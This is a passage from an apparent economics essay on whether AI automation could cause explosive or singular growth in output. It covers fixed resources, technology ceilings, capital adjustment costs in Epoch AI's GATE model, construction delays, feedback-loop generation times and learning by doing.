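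Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also objects to the model's structure, in which a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task in a fixed pattern. Actual inventors would concentrate on the tasks that hold everything else back, because those are the most valuable to automate. Jones himself notes in his slides that weak links earn high returns. If those returns attract research, the last tasks should be automated sooner than a fixed pattern implies, unless they are last because they are inherently hard.

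Coey also argues that the model cannot represent AI that improves AI, since it does not distinguish AI research from any other kind. This matters less than it seems. A 1% rise in research produces only a third of a per cent more ideas in the model, but each idea improves machines so much that they end up 1.4% better in the slow scenario and 3.3% better in the fast one. These returns fall between the 1 that Davidson and colleagues use for software and the 5 they use for chips. The model does lack a feedback loop within the AI industry that can run without waiting for the whole economy to grow and pay for more research.

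Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model, since society could produce them much faster than people. But capital there can already replace labour completely in any task it is good enough to do. Digital workers would change the result only if they could do tasks that other machines cannot, which is again a claim about the speed of automation. Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is far easier than building them.

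The dispute is mainly about how fast people's remaining tasks disappear. Jones and Tonetti offer two historical values for this rate, while their critics expect a much higher one but have not put it into a model. On current evidence, 1.7% a year looks too low for programming and similar work, but nobody has shown that it is too low for care, construction and negotiation.

### Land, energy and materials

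Some inputs cannot grow with the rest of the economy, however well AI works. Conversable Economist lists land and natural resources among them. Davidson and colleagues add such a fixed factor to the production of output and give it 10% of income. This raises the threshold for equal automation in all sectors only from 13% to 14%.

Even that overstates the change, because of rounding. If the fixed factor takes its 10% from capital and labour in proportion, capital's exponent falls from 0.4 to 0.36 and labour's from 0.6 to 0.54. The condition becomes

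0.84 × f_Y + f_S + 5 × f_H + 0.50 × f_A > 1

so the threshold moves from 13.3% to 13.6%. The weights on software and hardware research have not changed, and they supply most of the condition value. If half of all income went to the fixed factor, the threshold would still be only about 15%.

Better technology can thus more than offset a fixed supply of land when research has high returns. But when land receives 10% of income, fully automating production but not research gives a condition value of 0.84 instead of 1, so growth stays bounded. In Trammell and Korinek's example, land prevents super-exponential growth because technology improves at a fixed rate, so no research loop can compensate.

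Research might also need the fixed factor, for example for test sites or rare materials. If the factor makes up 10% of research inputs in every sector, the threshold rises only to about 15%.

The explosion survives a fixed supply of land because inputs are assumed to combine by multiplication, which lets an economy make up for scarce land with ever more of everything else. If other inputs are instead poor substitutes for the fixed factor, the earlier formula for free tasks applies, with everything except that factor becoming free. A resource that accounts for 10% of costs then limits output to ten times its present level at σ = 0.5, and to 2.7 times at σ = 0.3. Automation can raise this limit only by finding ways to get more from the same resource.

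Few resources are this strictly fixed. Land comes close, but people can build more power stations and open new mines, and higher prices encourage both. For energy and most materials, the speed at which supply can expand matters more than any fixed limit.

### Ceilings on technology

Getting more from the same resource is a form of technological progress, and such progress almost certainly can't continue for ever with the same returns, although the explosion condition assumes that it can. A chip needs some minimum of energy and space for each operation, and a program needs some minimum of computation for a given job. Davidson and colleagues accept that such ceilings exist. The ceilings turn the explosion into an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then flattens out, so the condition can at most mark a temporary phase of super-exponential growth.

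A small change to the earlier example, in which output grows at first by 2% a year and becomes infinite after 50 years, shows what a ceiling does. Let M be the highest level that output can reach, as a multiple of its starting level, and let the feedback weaken as output approaches it:

dy/dt = 0.02 × y² × (1 − y/M)

The growth rate is 0.02 × y × (1 − y/M), where y is output and M is its ceiling, both measured as multiples of the starting level. Growth peaks at 0.5% times M, when output is half of M. A ceiling at ten times the starting level therefore gives peak growth of 5%, which few people would call an explosion. A ceiling at 60 times gives 30%, and one at 1,000 times gives 500%.

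With M = 60, growth passes 15% after about 46 years, peaks at 30% after 52 and falls back below 15% after 54, so it stays above 15% for about eight years. Measurements of the economy in year 45 would show accelerating growth and a condition value above 1. They would show almost nothing about the peak, which depends on a ceiling that has barely begun to affect growth by then.

The three kinds of technology may reach their ceilings at different times. When one does, further research in that field adds nothing, and its term drops out of the explosion condition. The thresholds below use Davidson and colleagues' parameter values and assume the same automated share in every sector.

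| Technologies at their ceiling | Condition value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.53 × f | 13% |
| Software | 6.53 × f | 15% |
| Hardware | 2.53 × f | 39% |
| Hardware and software | 1.53 × f | 65% |
| All three | f | Never |

The ceiling on hardware matters most. If 20% of tasks were automated, growth would stop being explosive as soon as chips stopped improving. If 70% were automated, growth would continue to accelerate after both chips and software reached their limits, though probably much more slowly, because general technology improves far less quickly than either.

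Once all three have stopped improving, a fully automated economy could still grow by building more machines until land, energy or materials ran short. This growth might be very fast if machines could copy themselves quickly.

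## The cost of expanding capital quickly

A company that doubles its factories in one year has to outbid other buyers, pay overtime and move experienced workers from making goods to installing machines, whereas over twenty years it could hire builders in slack periods and train staff gradually. Economists call the extra cost of expanding fast an adjustment cost. The explosion condition leaves these costs out, which amounts to assuming that a dollar of investment always buys a dollar's worth of capital.

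### The quadratic form

Adjustment costs help investment theory avoid an awkward prediction. If fast expansion cost nothing extra, a firm that wanted 10% more capital would buy it all at once. Actual firms spread such purchases over years. That makes sense if costs rise more than proportionally with speed, because two years of 5% expansion are then cheaper than one year of 10%. In the standard form, the extra cost rises with the square of investment:

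I_K = I_k + a × I_k²/(2K)

Here I_K is what the firm spends in a year, I_k is the capital this buys, and K is the capital it already has. The parameter a sets the size of the cost. It is measured in years because I_k/K is a rate per year. If a = 2 and a firm expands its capital by 10% in a year, it pays on average 10% more than the basic price, and 20% more for the last machine.

A firm should keep expanding until the last machine costs as much as it is worth. Economists write q for the value of installed capital relative to its basic price. Relative to that same price, the last machine costs 1 + a × I_k/K, so the best rate of expansion is (q − 1)/a. If installed capital is worth 20% more than it costs to buy, a firm with a = 2 expands by 10% a year, and a firm with a = 1 by 20%. *Investment adjustment costs* (Groth and Khan, 2007) cites work of this kind from the 1980s by Hayashi, Abel and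 Blanchard, and Shapiro.

Investment at individual factories is less smooth than quadratic costs imply. Wu (2015), in *Investment frictions and aggregate output loss*, lists two other costs: a fixed cost of investing at all, and irreversibility, meaning that a firm cannot undo an investment without a loss. Both encourage firms to wait and then invest in bursts. Cooper and Haltiwanger (2006), in *On the Nature of Capital Adjustment Costs*, found that a mixture of smooth and lumpy costs best fits data on individual plants. The bursts largely average out across an industry or a whole economy, so the quadratic form is a reasonable choice for a growth model.

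### How large the costs are

*Estimating UK capital adjustment costs* (Groth, 2005) used data on 34 British industries from 1970 to 2000. It estimated that a 1% rise in investment reduced the value firms added in production by about 0.06%, because firms diverted resources to installation. After a change in the cost of capital, the capital stock took around twelve years to reach its new long-run level. The journal version, *Quantifying UK Capital Adjustment Costs* (Groth, 2008), estimated the loss at 0.05% and the adjustment period again at around twelve years.

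These percentages can be converted roughly into a value of a. In the quadratic form, a 1% rise in investment costs a × (I_k/K) × (I_k/Y) per cent of output. If investment is a tenth of the capital stock and a fifth of output, which are round numbers for a rich country, a cost of 0.06% of output corresponds to a = 3. Adjustment costs then add 15% to the average price of new capital, which is noticeable but not prohibitive.

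An economy growing by 30% a year would have to expand its capital several times faster than Britain did, so estimates from British data cannot show whether costs would follow the same curve at that speed.

Adjustment costs might also depend on how fast investment itself changes, since plans are hard to rewrite at short notice. Business-cycle models often include these costs because they explain why investment responds slowly to interest rates. But when Groth and Khan used industry data to estimate a model that allowed both kinds of cost, the weight on changes in investment was close to zero in both Britain and the United States. Their statistical instruments were weak, so this is only moderate evidence for the traditional form.

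### Adjustment costs in Epoch AI's model

*GATE* (2025) presents Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which includes adjustment costs. In the model, society can spend money on AI chips and on research into better chips and software. Together these determine effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. Some of this compute trains larger AI systems, which can do more kinds of task, and the rest runs those systems as digital workers. Digital workers, people and ordinary capital produce output, which pays for the next round of spending. Tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with a default elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, so the scarcest tasks limit output.

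For ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines, *GATE* uses the quadratic formula above, with *a* set to 1 year by default. Users can choose values from 0.5 to 2. The appendix cites Groth's estimates of roughly 1 to 3 for Britain and other estimates ranging from 0.1 to 10.

For AI chips, the costs rise much more steeply. Let i be a year's spending as a fraction of what the existing stock would cost at basic prices, and x the resulting expansion of the stock before depreciation. Then

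i = [(1 + a × x)^χ − 1]/(χ × a)

The exponent χ (chi) is 4 by default and a is 2 years. Setting χ = 2 gives the quadratic formula again. Epoch AI chose the higher exponent by judgement rather than statistical estimation, because chip-making depends on specialised machines, materials and packaging that suppliers cannot quickly make more of.

Suppose an economy has capital worth four times its yearly output, close to the ratio in GATE's starting values, and invests all its output. Without adjustment costs, its capital expands by 25% a year before depreciation. With a = 5, the formula becomes x + 2.5x² = 0.25, which gives an expansion rate x of about 17%. With the default a = 1, the rate is about 22%.

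| Yearly spending, relative to the value of the existing stock | Ordinary capital, a = 1 (default) | Ordinary capital, a = 5 | AI chips (default) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.9% | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| 25% | 22% | 17% | 16% |
| 100% | 73% | 46% | 37% |
| 400% | 200% | 108% | 70% |

The choice of formula hardly matters at ordinary rates of investment. At very high rates, doubling the expansion takes about four times the spending for ordinary capital and about sixteen times for the chip stock.

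The appendix overstates the adjustment costs of ordinary capital. In its example, an economy with a = 1 that invests an amount equal to its capital stock in one year wastes around 70% of the money on these costs. By the formula, it would waste only 27%, and the other 73% would become capital. Wasting 70% would require an a of nearly 16 years, far outside the range the model allows.

In Britain, Groth found less sign of adjustment costs for computers, software and telecommunications equipment than for other capital. This is consistent with steep costs for expanding the supply of chips, because Groth measured disruption inside firms in one country. British firms could buy more computers in the 1990s without straining the world's chip factories. If companies everywhere want several times as many AI chips in the same year, chipmakers have to build more factories, even if installing the chips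 costs little.

### Prevention or delay

The following derivation adds the quadratic cost to the model of Davidson and colleagues, and is new.

Suppose the economy is on a balanced growth path, with capital growing at rate g and wearing out at rate δ. Capital must then expand by g + δ each year before depreciation, and the spending this takes, relative to the capital stock, is

I_K/K = (g + δ) + a × (g + δ)²/2

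Every term on the right is constant, so the ratio of investment to capital is constant too. Since society invests a fixed share of output, output and capital must grow at the same rate, as they do without adjustment costs. All the equations behind the condition value V are therefore unchanged, and the threshold is still 1. The same argument works for chips, with an exponent of 4.

Below the threshold, adjustment costs, like faster depreciation, make the economy poorer without changing its long-run growth rate. In the earlier example, where the economy grew by 3% a year and 5% of capital wore out each year, capital settled at 2.5 times yearly output. With adjustment costs of a = 5, it settles at about 2.1 times.

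Above the threshold, output can still reach infinity at a finite date, as a simple example shows. Suppose that every 1% of extra capital raises output by 2%, because output also pays for research, and ignore depreciation. Without adjustment costs, the growth rate of capital, g, then rises at speed g². With the quadratic cost it rises at speed

dg/dt = g² × (1 + a × g/2)/(1 + a × g)

The fraction starts near 1 when growth is slow and falls towards one half when growth is fast. Adjustment costs therefore never slow the acceleration by more than half, whatever the value of a. With an exponent of 4 the acceleration could slow to a quarter of its speed, but no further. Integrating the equation gives the time left before capital becomes infinite:

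1/g + (a/2) × ln(1 + 2/(a × g))

| Current growth rate of capital | Years left, no adjustment costs | Years left, a = 1 | Years left, a = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 52.3 | 57.6 |
| 8% | 12.5 | 14.1 | 17.0 |
| 32% | 3.1 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The delay from adjustment costs is short when measured from today's growth rates. Most of it comes in the last decade or so, when a few extra years would most help people trying to adapt. The delay also gives the economy more time to reach technological limits before growth becomes extreme.

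In the full model, with several kinds of technology, the threshold does not change, for a similar reason. At high growth rates, the quadratic cost makes the growth rate of capital proportional to the square root of Y/K. The square root halves both the boost from more output and the drag from existing capital, so the balance between them is the same.

### If investment has a ceiling

All this depends on a feature of the formula that no one has tested, namely that more spending always buys faster expansion, however poor the exchange rate becomes. Groth and Khan write the cost differently, as a share of investment that goes to waste, and a share cannot exceed 100%. One simple formula of this type is

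x = i × (1 − a × i/2)

where i is spending relative to the capital stock and x is the expansion it buys. If a = 1 and spending is 10% of the capital stock, this formula and the quadratic one both give an expansion of about 9.5%. Data from an ordinary economy could not distinguish them. But under this formula, capital can never expand by more than 1/(2a) a year, which is 50% if a = 1 and 10% if a = 5. Beyond that point, extra spending gets in its own way and buys less.

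A ceiling like this does break the feedback loop through output. Once the stocks of capital and chips are growing as fast as they can, a richer society cannot use its wealth to expand them any faster. In the condition value, the terms for automated production and for general research drop out, because both work by raising output and so paying for more computing. What remains is

f_S × r_S + f_H × r_H > 1

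This sum covers only the technological loops through software and chip design, which cause an explosion by themselves if AI can do 17% of tasks in both kinds of research. With 15% of tasks automated everywhere, the economy would explode without the ceiling, but with it the sum is 0.9 and growth stays bounded. At 20%, the sum is 1.2 and AI labour explodes even with the ceiling.

The loop through chip design can continue only if the ceiling applies to the number of chips, not to total computing power. New designs also have no effect until someone manufactures them. If the ceiling applies to total computing power, software research is the only loop left, and estimates of its returns do not establish whether it could cause an explosion alone.

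Even an explosion in the capability of AI systems and the labour they supply might not produce explosive growth in output. If labour is as poor a substitute for capital as the studies cited by Jones and Tonetti suggest, the slow-growing stock of buildings and machines would hold output back.

### What GATE's results show

Under the GATE model's default settings, world output grows more than 20% a year once AI can do about 30% of tasks, according to Potlogea and Ho's *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025). For growth to exceed 30%, AI must be able to do 50% to 70% of tasks. The default run also produces 23% growth for 2027, which Potlogea and Ho, who worked on the model, call far too aggressive to be plausible. World growth would have to rise more than sevenfold within months.

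Adjustment costs matter little for ordinary capital. If capital grows by 23% a year and 6.5% of it wears out, the model's default adjustment costs raise the cost of investment by only about 15%. The amount of output available to invest is a much tighter limit. At today's ratio of capital to output, investing all output would make capital grow by 18.5% a year after depreciation without adjustment costs, and by 16% with them. Output growth of 23% must therefore come mostly from digital workers. If ordinary capital grew by 10%, the combined labour of people and AI would have to grow by about 30%.

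By contrast, GATE's starting values imply severe costs for expanding the stock of chips quickly. The model starts in 2025 with enough computing power for 10^28 operations a year, and a dollar buys hardware that performs 10^18 operations a year. The whole stock is therefore worth $10 billion at basic prices, yet the appendix puts yearly spending on chips at $200 billion. Taken literally, the cost formula implies that this spending buys chips worth only about $13 billion at basic prices, so buyers pay almost sixteen times the basic price.

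Nobody paid anything close to the implied price in 2024, and GATE's basic price is already based on what a leading AI chip sold for. The implied price is so high partly because the appendix cuts its estimate of the world's computing power by a factor of ten, on the grounds that much of it isn't available for AI. Without that cut, the implied price would be about four times normal, which still looks too high.

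Growth is very fast in GATE despite steep adjustment costs for chips. Full automation is so valuable in the model that the best plan is to pay these costs. The plan invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025 alone, and if half of that went to chips, the stock would still grow at a rate of 450% a year. The model's growth figures are therefore a poor guide to how fast the chip industry could grow at companies' actual level of spending. Halving the adjustment costs might change the results less than using a more realistic investment plan would.

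GATE also can't show whether adjustment costs prevent an explosion, because its growth is bounded for other reasons. General technology never improves in the model, and chips, software and the heat that computers can safely release all have ceilings. Epoch AI left out general technological progress partly because including it would often have produced hyperbolic growth, which is hard to handle in a model that computes the best plan over all future time. GATE's assumed returns to chip research are also conservative. In the long run, 1% more spending on it improves chips by about 1.8%, whereas Davidson and colleagues assume that 1% more research labour improves them by 5%.

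### Signs of strain in supply

Prices show more directly what happens when AI companies all expand at the same time. Memory is the clearest case. During 2025, manufacturers moved production towards the fast memory that AI chips need, and by the end of the year ordinary memory had become sharply more expensive for everyone else. Buyers of gas turbines and large transformers faced higher prices and long queues, and data centre builders competed for a limited number of electricians. A convex cost, one that rises faster than the rate of expansion, seems most plausible for these inputs.

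Adjustment costs in GATE use up resources, as when a firm takes engineers away from production. By contrast, when memory becomes scarce, much of the higher price is profit for the companies that make it. Buyers still get less for their money, so AI companies expand more slowly, but the extra money goes to firms with a strong reason to build more factories. Price rises can therefore overstate the resources that fast expansion uses up, even if they correctly measure the added expense for buyers.

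Prices could also help to distinguish adjustment costs from a fixed resource. If adjustment costs are the cause, the price premium should depend on how fast supply is expanding and fade when growth slows, even though the industry is by then much larger. If some input is fixed, the premium should remain after growth slows and rise further as the industry gets bigger. A few years of high prices during a boom would fit both explanations. The distinction matters because a premium caused by speed doesn't change the threshold for a growth explosion, while a fixed input with no good substitute can stop the explosion.

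## Time to build and the length of feedback loops

Some capital takes time to put in place however much a company pays. A power station ordered today can't be running tomorrow, because concrete has to set, turbines have to arrive and officials have to approve the grid connection. Economists call the wait between paying for capital and being able to use it "time to build". The quadratic formula in the previous section leaves out this wait, because it lets a company expand as fast as it likes if it pays enough.

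Kydland and Prescott (1982) made the idea standard with *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations*, which sought to explain booms and recessions in the United States after the Second World War. They noted that ships and factories take time to build, and argued that models in which firms finish every investment within a single period were inadequate, even when those models included adjustment costs.

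Firms spend very little during the early months of a building project. Christiano and Todd (1996), in *Time to Plan and Aggregate Fluctuations*, cite a survey in which large industrial projects took 22 months on average, including seven months at the start for plans, finance and permits. In a separate sample of 25 projects, firms spent less than 5% of the total cost during the first three months. A richer firm can hire more architects during planning, but it still has to wait for the local authority to issue permits.

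Time to build turned out to matter little for business cycles. Kydland and Prescott got much the same results whether projects took one quarter or four. It matters more when growth is fast. If a factory takes two years to build, an economy growing 2% a year will be 4% larger by the time it opens, while one that doubles its output every year will be four times as large.

### Delays and exponential growth

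Suppose machines do all the work, technology never improves, and society invests a fixed share of output. Ignoring depreciation, capital then grows at a constant rate, G. With a delay of T years, the capital that comes into use today depends on investment from T years ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of e^(gT). The growth rate, g, is therefore the solution to

g = G × e^(−g×T)

Bambi (2008), in *Endogenous growth and time-to-build*, proves that an economy of this type still has exactly one balanced growth path, which it approaches in oscillations. The table lists the equation's solutions for several delays, with all rates continuously compounded.

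| Growth without delay | 1-year delay | 2-year delay | 5-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 8.4% | 7.0% |
| 30% | 24% | 20% | 15% |
| 100% | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| 1,000% | 175% | 110% | 57% |

A five-year delay barely affects growth at ordinary rates but almost caps it at very high ones. In the last column, raising G tenfold from 100% to 1,000% only about doubles actual growth. *An age structured demographic theory of technological change* (2013) similarly finds that growth in single technologies, such as power plants, is limited by the completion of new capacity when construction takes much longer than reinvestment. Erdil and Besiroglu find that delays of a few years would leave growth after full automation at roughly 60% of what it would otherwise be. The equation gives about the same figure for a three-year delay when G is 30%.

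### Why a fixed delay rules out infinity

A fixed delay has a more drastic effect on an explosion. If dA/dt = A² and A starts at 1, then A becomes infinite at t = 1. Now suppose that progress depends on the AI systems that existed T years earlier:

dA/dt = f(A(t − T))

During the first T years, the right-hand side depends only on values of A from before the start, which are finite. A therefore rises at a finite speed and is still finite after T years. The values from those years determine progress over the next T years, so the same argument applies. Any date is a finite number of T-year periods away, so A is finite at every date, however steeply f rises.

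In a stepwise version of A² growth, each step adds the square of the current value. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then over three million. The number of digits roughly doubles with each step, so growth is super-exponential, but A always stays finite.

We can apply the same rule to the earlier economy that starts at 2% growth and becomes infinite after 50 years, so that output at the start of each loop determines how much the whole loop adds.

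| | No delay | 2-year loop | 5-year loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output in year 40 | 5 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Output in year 50 | Infinite | 11 | 6.1 |
| Output in year 60 | – | 1,343 | 20 |
| Output in year 70 | – | About 10^57 | 398 |
| Growth exceeds 30% a year from | Year 46 | Year 54 | Year 65 |

With the delays, output no longer becomes infinite, but 10^57 is no more believable. The delays also postpone 30% growth by 8 years in one case and 19 in the other, which would matter a great deal to people living at the time.

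Delays do not change the threshold in the explosion condition. On a balanced growth path, every quantity grows at a constant rate, so the growth rates are the same whether research uses today's AI labour or that of two years ago. A condition value above 1 still makes balanced growth impossible. But with a fixed delay in every loop, an economy above the threshold grows super-exponentially without reaching infinity in finite time.

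A single feedback loop without a delay could still produce a singularity if it were strong enough by itself. If new software came into use instantly while chips and buildings took years, the outcome would depend on whether f_S × r_S was above 1. With the earlier value of about 1 for r_S, even full automation of software research would only bring the product to about 1.

### When the loop itself gets faster

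Better AI might also shorten the delays. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* allows for this by giving every trip round the feedback loop its own generation time. Let T_n be the time the nth trip takes and ΔA_n the capability it adds. Ord proves that capability becomes infinite at a finite date exactly when two conditions hold:

- The generation times T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … have a finite total, so that infinitely many trips fit into a finite time.
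- The gains ΔA_1 + ΔA_2 + ΔA_3 + … add up to more than any finite number.

If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many trips around the feedback loop fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, capability has a ceiling. If the generation times have a finite total but the gains do not, infinitely many trips take place before some date, and together they raise capability above every finite level.

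Ord's simplest example comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computer chips, and then run on the faster chips themselves. The next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if the doublings take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on, their total time grows without limit and no singularity occurs. The same is true if the time per doubling can never fall below some minimum, even a minute.

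This classification is a poor guide to speed, as another of Ord's examples shows when the dates are worked out. In one loop, the nth trip takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A, starting from A = 1. In the other, the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. The first loop never reaches a singularity, but A has 620 digits after 25 months. The second does reach one, after about a century of much smaller improvements.

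Ord thinks generation times almost certainly have a minimum, which is the basis of the four-phase picture of an intelligence explosion described earlier. In that picture, the growth rate rises while AI shortens each cycle of the feedback loop, then settles at machine speed when the cycles can get no shorter.

Growth in the machine-speed phase can still be extremely fast. If each trip around the feedback loop improves capability by 50%, capability grows 50% a year when a trip takes a year and 130-fold a year when it takes a month. Growth in this phase is exponential only if every trip multiplies capability by the same factor, an assumption Ord calls plausible but does not test. If each trip added a fixed amount, growth would be linear. If the improvements kept getting proportionally larger, as in the sequence 1, 2, 6, 42, growth would stay super-exponential even with generation times at their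 minimum.

Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times. Doubling times can't replace these, because a doubling time depends on both how long a trip around the feedback loop takes and how much it achieves. In the sequence above, the doubling time falls towards zero even though every trip takes the same amount of time.

### How long the delays are now

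The table matches some current delays to the feedback loops they slow.

| Delay | Recent length | Feedback loop |
|---|---|---|
| Training a leading AI model | About 3 months in early 2025 | Better software speeds up software research |
| Building a large AI data centre | 1 to 3.6 years | Output pays for more computing power |
| Building a chip factory | About 3 to 4 years | Output pays for more chips, and new designs reach production |
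| Connecting a US power plant to the grid | About 5 years | Output pays for more electricity, which both computing and industry need |
| Developing a new way to print chips | Decades | Hardware research improves chips |

The data centre figures come from GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), which describes Epoch AI's satellite and permit data. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the time from empty land to operation at under two years for the largest sites. Epoch AI measures from the first visible land clearing or construction, which leaves out most of the planning. It also assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation unless there is evidence of a longer wait, so part of the build time is an estimate.

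Chip factories usually take longer. The chipmaker TSMC began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. Its factory in Kumamoto, Japan, took less than three years, which suggests that location matters as well as machinery.

Electricity has the longest queue. A typical new US power plant waits well over three years for a grid agreement and more than five to start operating, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures summarised by the American Public Power Association in July 2026. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) gives a median of 4.8 years for plants that opened in the first half of 2026, down from 5.5. In 2005, the median time in the queue was 20 months, according to the business association Advanced Energy United (2026). These figures cover only plants that get built, and most proposed capacity does not.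 By the end of 2025, developers had withdrawn 75% of the capacity they requested between 2000 and 2020, and only 13% was running.

Data centres nonetheless seem to grow faster than their construction times should allow. The largest site takes up to two years to build, yet the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. Companies do this by starting bigger projects before the earlier ones have earned anything. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at five of the largest technology companies would exceed the cash from their operations within months.

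An industry can grow quickly while it is small because it can draw labour, materials and credit from the rest of the economy. Investment in computing infrastructure was 1.4% of US output in early 2026. The world economy has no larger economy to draw on, so the growth of data centres is weak evidence of how fast total output could grow.

### Training runs and the software loop

Software research needs no new buildings, but a new generation of AI models usually requires a training run, which takes time. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates how much retraining would slow the acceleration. Its central guess is that, after full automation, software efficiency would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled.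 With retraining, it would have to double six times, because one doubling would be used to halve the length of the training run instead of making the model more capable. The acceleration would therefore take about 20% longer.

Retraining delays progress more if automation arrives suddenly, before companies have shortened their training runs. In one of Forethought's simulations, software becomes infinitely efficient in 5 months if there is no retraining, 10 months if the first training run lasts 30 days, and 16 months if it lasts 100 days. Forethought concludes that an explosion in under 10 months is unlikely if training still takes 3 months at the start.

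Software reaches infinity in these simulations only because training can become faster without limit. Ord points out that training time would eventually reach a minimum, which would end the singular growth. On the other hand, Forethought leaves out the gains developers can make without training a new model, by improving an existing model's tools and prompts or reducing its running costs. These feedback loops can take seconds, but Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same. That seems likely for prompts and tools but less certain for methods that reduce running costs.

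### Whether AI can shorten the delays

Some delays are much longer than physically necessary. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, xAI reportedly built its Colossus 1 data centre in 122 days after hearing that it would take two years. Projects in Texas connect to the grid about two years sooner than those in the rest of the country, according to a summary of a grid bill from the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee. Texas uses the same turbines and wires, so much of the wait elsewhere must come from rules and procedures.

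AI could probably shorten the planning phase, which took a third of the time in Christiano and Todd's survey. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* expects AI companies to use hundreds of millions of AI workers to speed up chip production, because the chips would be very profitable. Robots could then take over construction. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says people would have to help build the first capable robots, so industrial growth would start gradually. But AI could shorten this stage by designing the robots and directing the people building them.

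These arguments are good reasons to expect shorter delays in a world with advanced AI, but weaker reasons to expect delays to shrink on their own as the economy grows, which a singularity would require. The wait for a US grid connection tripled between 2005 and 2025, even though the country became richer and its computers much better. Officials and courts also determine how long a permit takes, and AI workers can speed that up only if people let them.

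The software loop can run without waiting for construction, but it is also the loop whose strength is most in doubt. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, estimate the chance that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles. They give software about 50%, chip technology 65% and chip production, including robots that build the factories, 80%. This ranking is almost the reverse of the ranking by speed, because chip production has to wait for factories and power stations, while the software loop could run in weeks.

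### What this means for yearly growth in output

Gross domestic product (GDP) includes construction as it happens, so a boom in factory building raises GDP growth before any of the factories open. Better software can also raise output within months, because existing data centres can run it immediately. Both can cause an early surge in growth despite construction delays, which matter mainly later, when further growth needs more physical capital.

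Construction delays make rapid growth harder to achieve, as the earlier equation shows. If the economy grows 30% a year and capital takes two years to build, output is 1.7 times what it was when work on today's new factories began. With a five-year delay, it is 3.7 times as large. To grow as fast as it would without the delay, society must invest a share of output larger by that factor, or get that much more output from each machine. If output doubles every year, the factors are 4 and 32. A country that now invests a fifth of its output can raise that share at most fivefold, so doubling output every year with a five-year delay would also require far more productive machines.

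Growth of 30% a year is therefore compatible with construction times of about two years, if automation makes capital several times more productive. It would be much harder to sustain with today's five-year wait for electricity, unless companies generate their own. For example, Epoch AI describes a plan for OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, to start with on-site gas turbines and connect to the grid later. Growth above 100% a year would probably need delays of a year or less throughout the economy, including in mining, chip-making and power.

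Delays also cast doubt on early dates for an explosion in output. In the best-known simulation by Davidson and colleagues, which reaches infinity within six years, the feedback loops through chips and output push the economy past the threshold for explosive growth. At current construction times, about two generations of chip factories and one new grid connection could be built in those six years.

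## Learning by doing

A new factory usually becomes more productive over its first months, as workers find quicker ways to do each job and engineers fix unforeseen faults. Economists call this learning by doing. The classic evidence comes from aircraft production, where the engineer T. P. Wright found in 1936 that the labour needed to build the Nth airframe was proportional to N^(−1/3), according to Geanakoplos in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*. Each doubling of the total number built reduced the labour needed for the next airframe by about 21%.

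The economist Kenneth Arrow built a theory of growth on this kind of experience in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962). Earlier models had treated technological progress as a trend that continued over time, which Arrow called "basically a confession of ignorance". After surveying theories of learning, Arrow concluded that people learn by solving new problems, not by repeating familiar tasks. Wright's curve seemed to suggest the opposite, since it came from building much the same thing repeatedly. Experience can contribute to a growth explosion if such curves continue forever, but learning that depends on new problems eventually stops unless someone keeps inventing.

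A company can speed up research by hiring more researchers or running more copies of an AI system, but it has to build a thousand aircraft to learn from building them. This learning costs nothing extra, though, if the company was going to build and sell the aircraft anyway.

Some of what looks like learning has other causes. Thompson (2012) points out in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that Wright offered three explanations for the falling costs and was careful not to call the result a learning curve. In another famous case, American shipyards greatly increased output per worker while building Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn* traces much of the gain at Calship, one of the largest yards, to extra machinery and lower quality, which showed up as a higher risk of dangerous fractures.

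### How learning could feed an explosion

The following derivation is new, though its parts are standard. Let X be cumulative output, meaning everything the economy has produced so far, and let productivity be X^θ (θ is theta). Output is then

Y = X^θ × K^κ × L^(1−κ)

where κ (kappa) is capital's exponent after automation, α + f × (1 − α). As before, α is its exponent without AI and f is the automated share. Suppose that the workforce is constant and that nothing wears out. Society invests a fixed share of output, so in the long run capital grows in step with X. Output is therefore proportional to X^(κ+θ). Because output is also the speed at which X increases,

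dX/dt = constant × X^(κ+θ)

This is the power law dy/dt = y^p again, with p = κ + θ, so the economy explodes if

α + f × (1 − α) + θ > 1

With α = 0.4 and θ = 0.2, the automated share must exceed two thirds. The table gives the threshold for other values of θ. Its last column assumes that machines do everything and that growth starts at 3% a year.

| θ | Productivity gain when cumulative output doubles | Automated share needed | Years to infinity with full automation |
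|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% | 83% | 333 |
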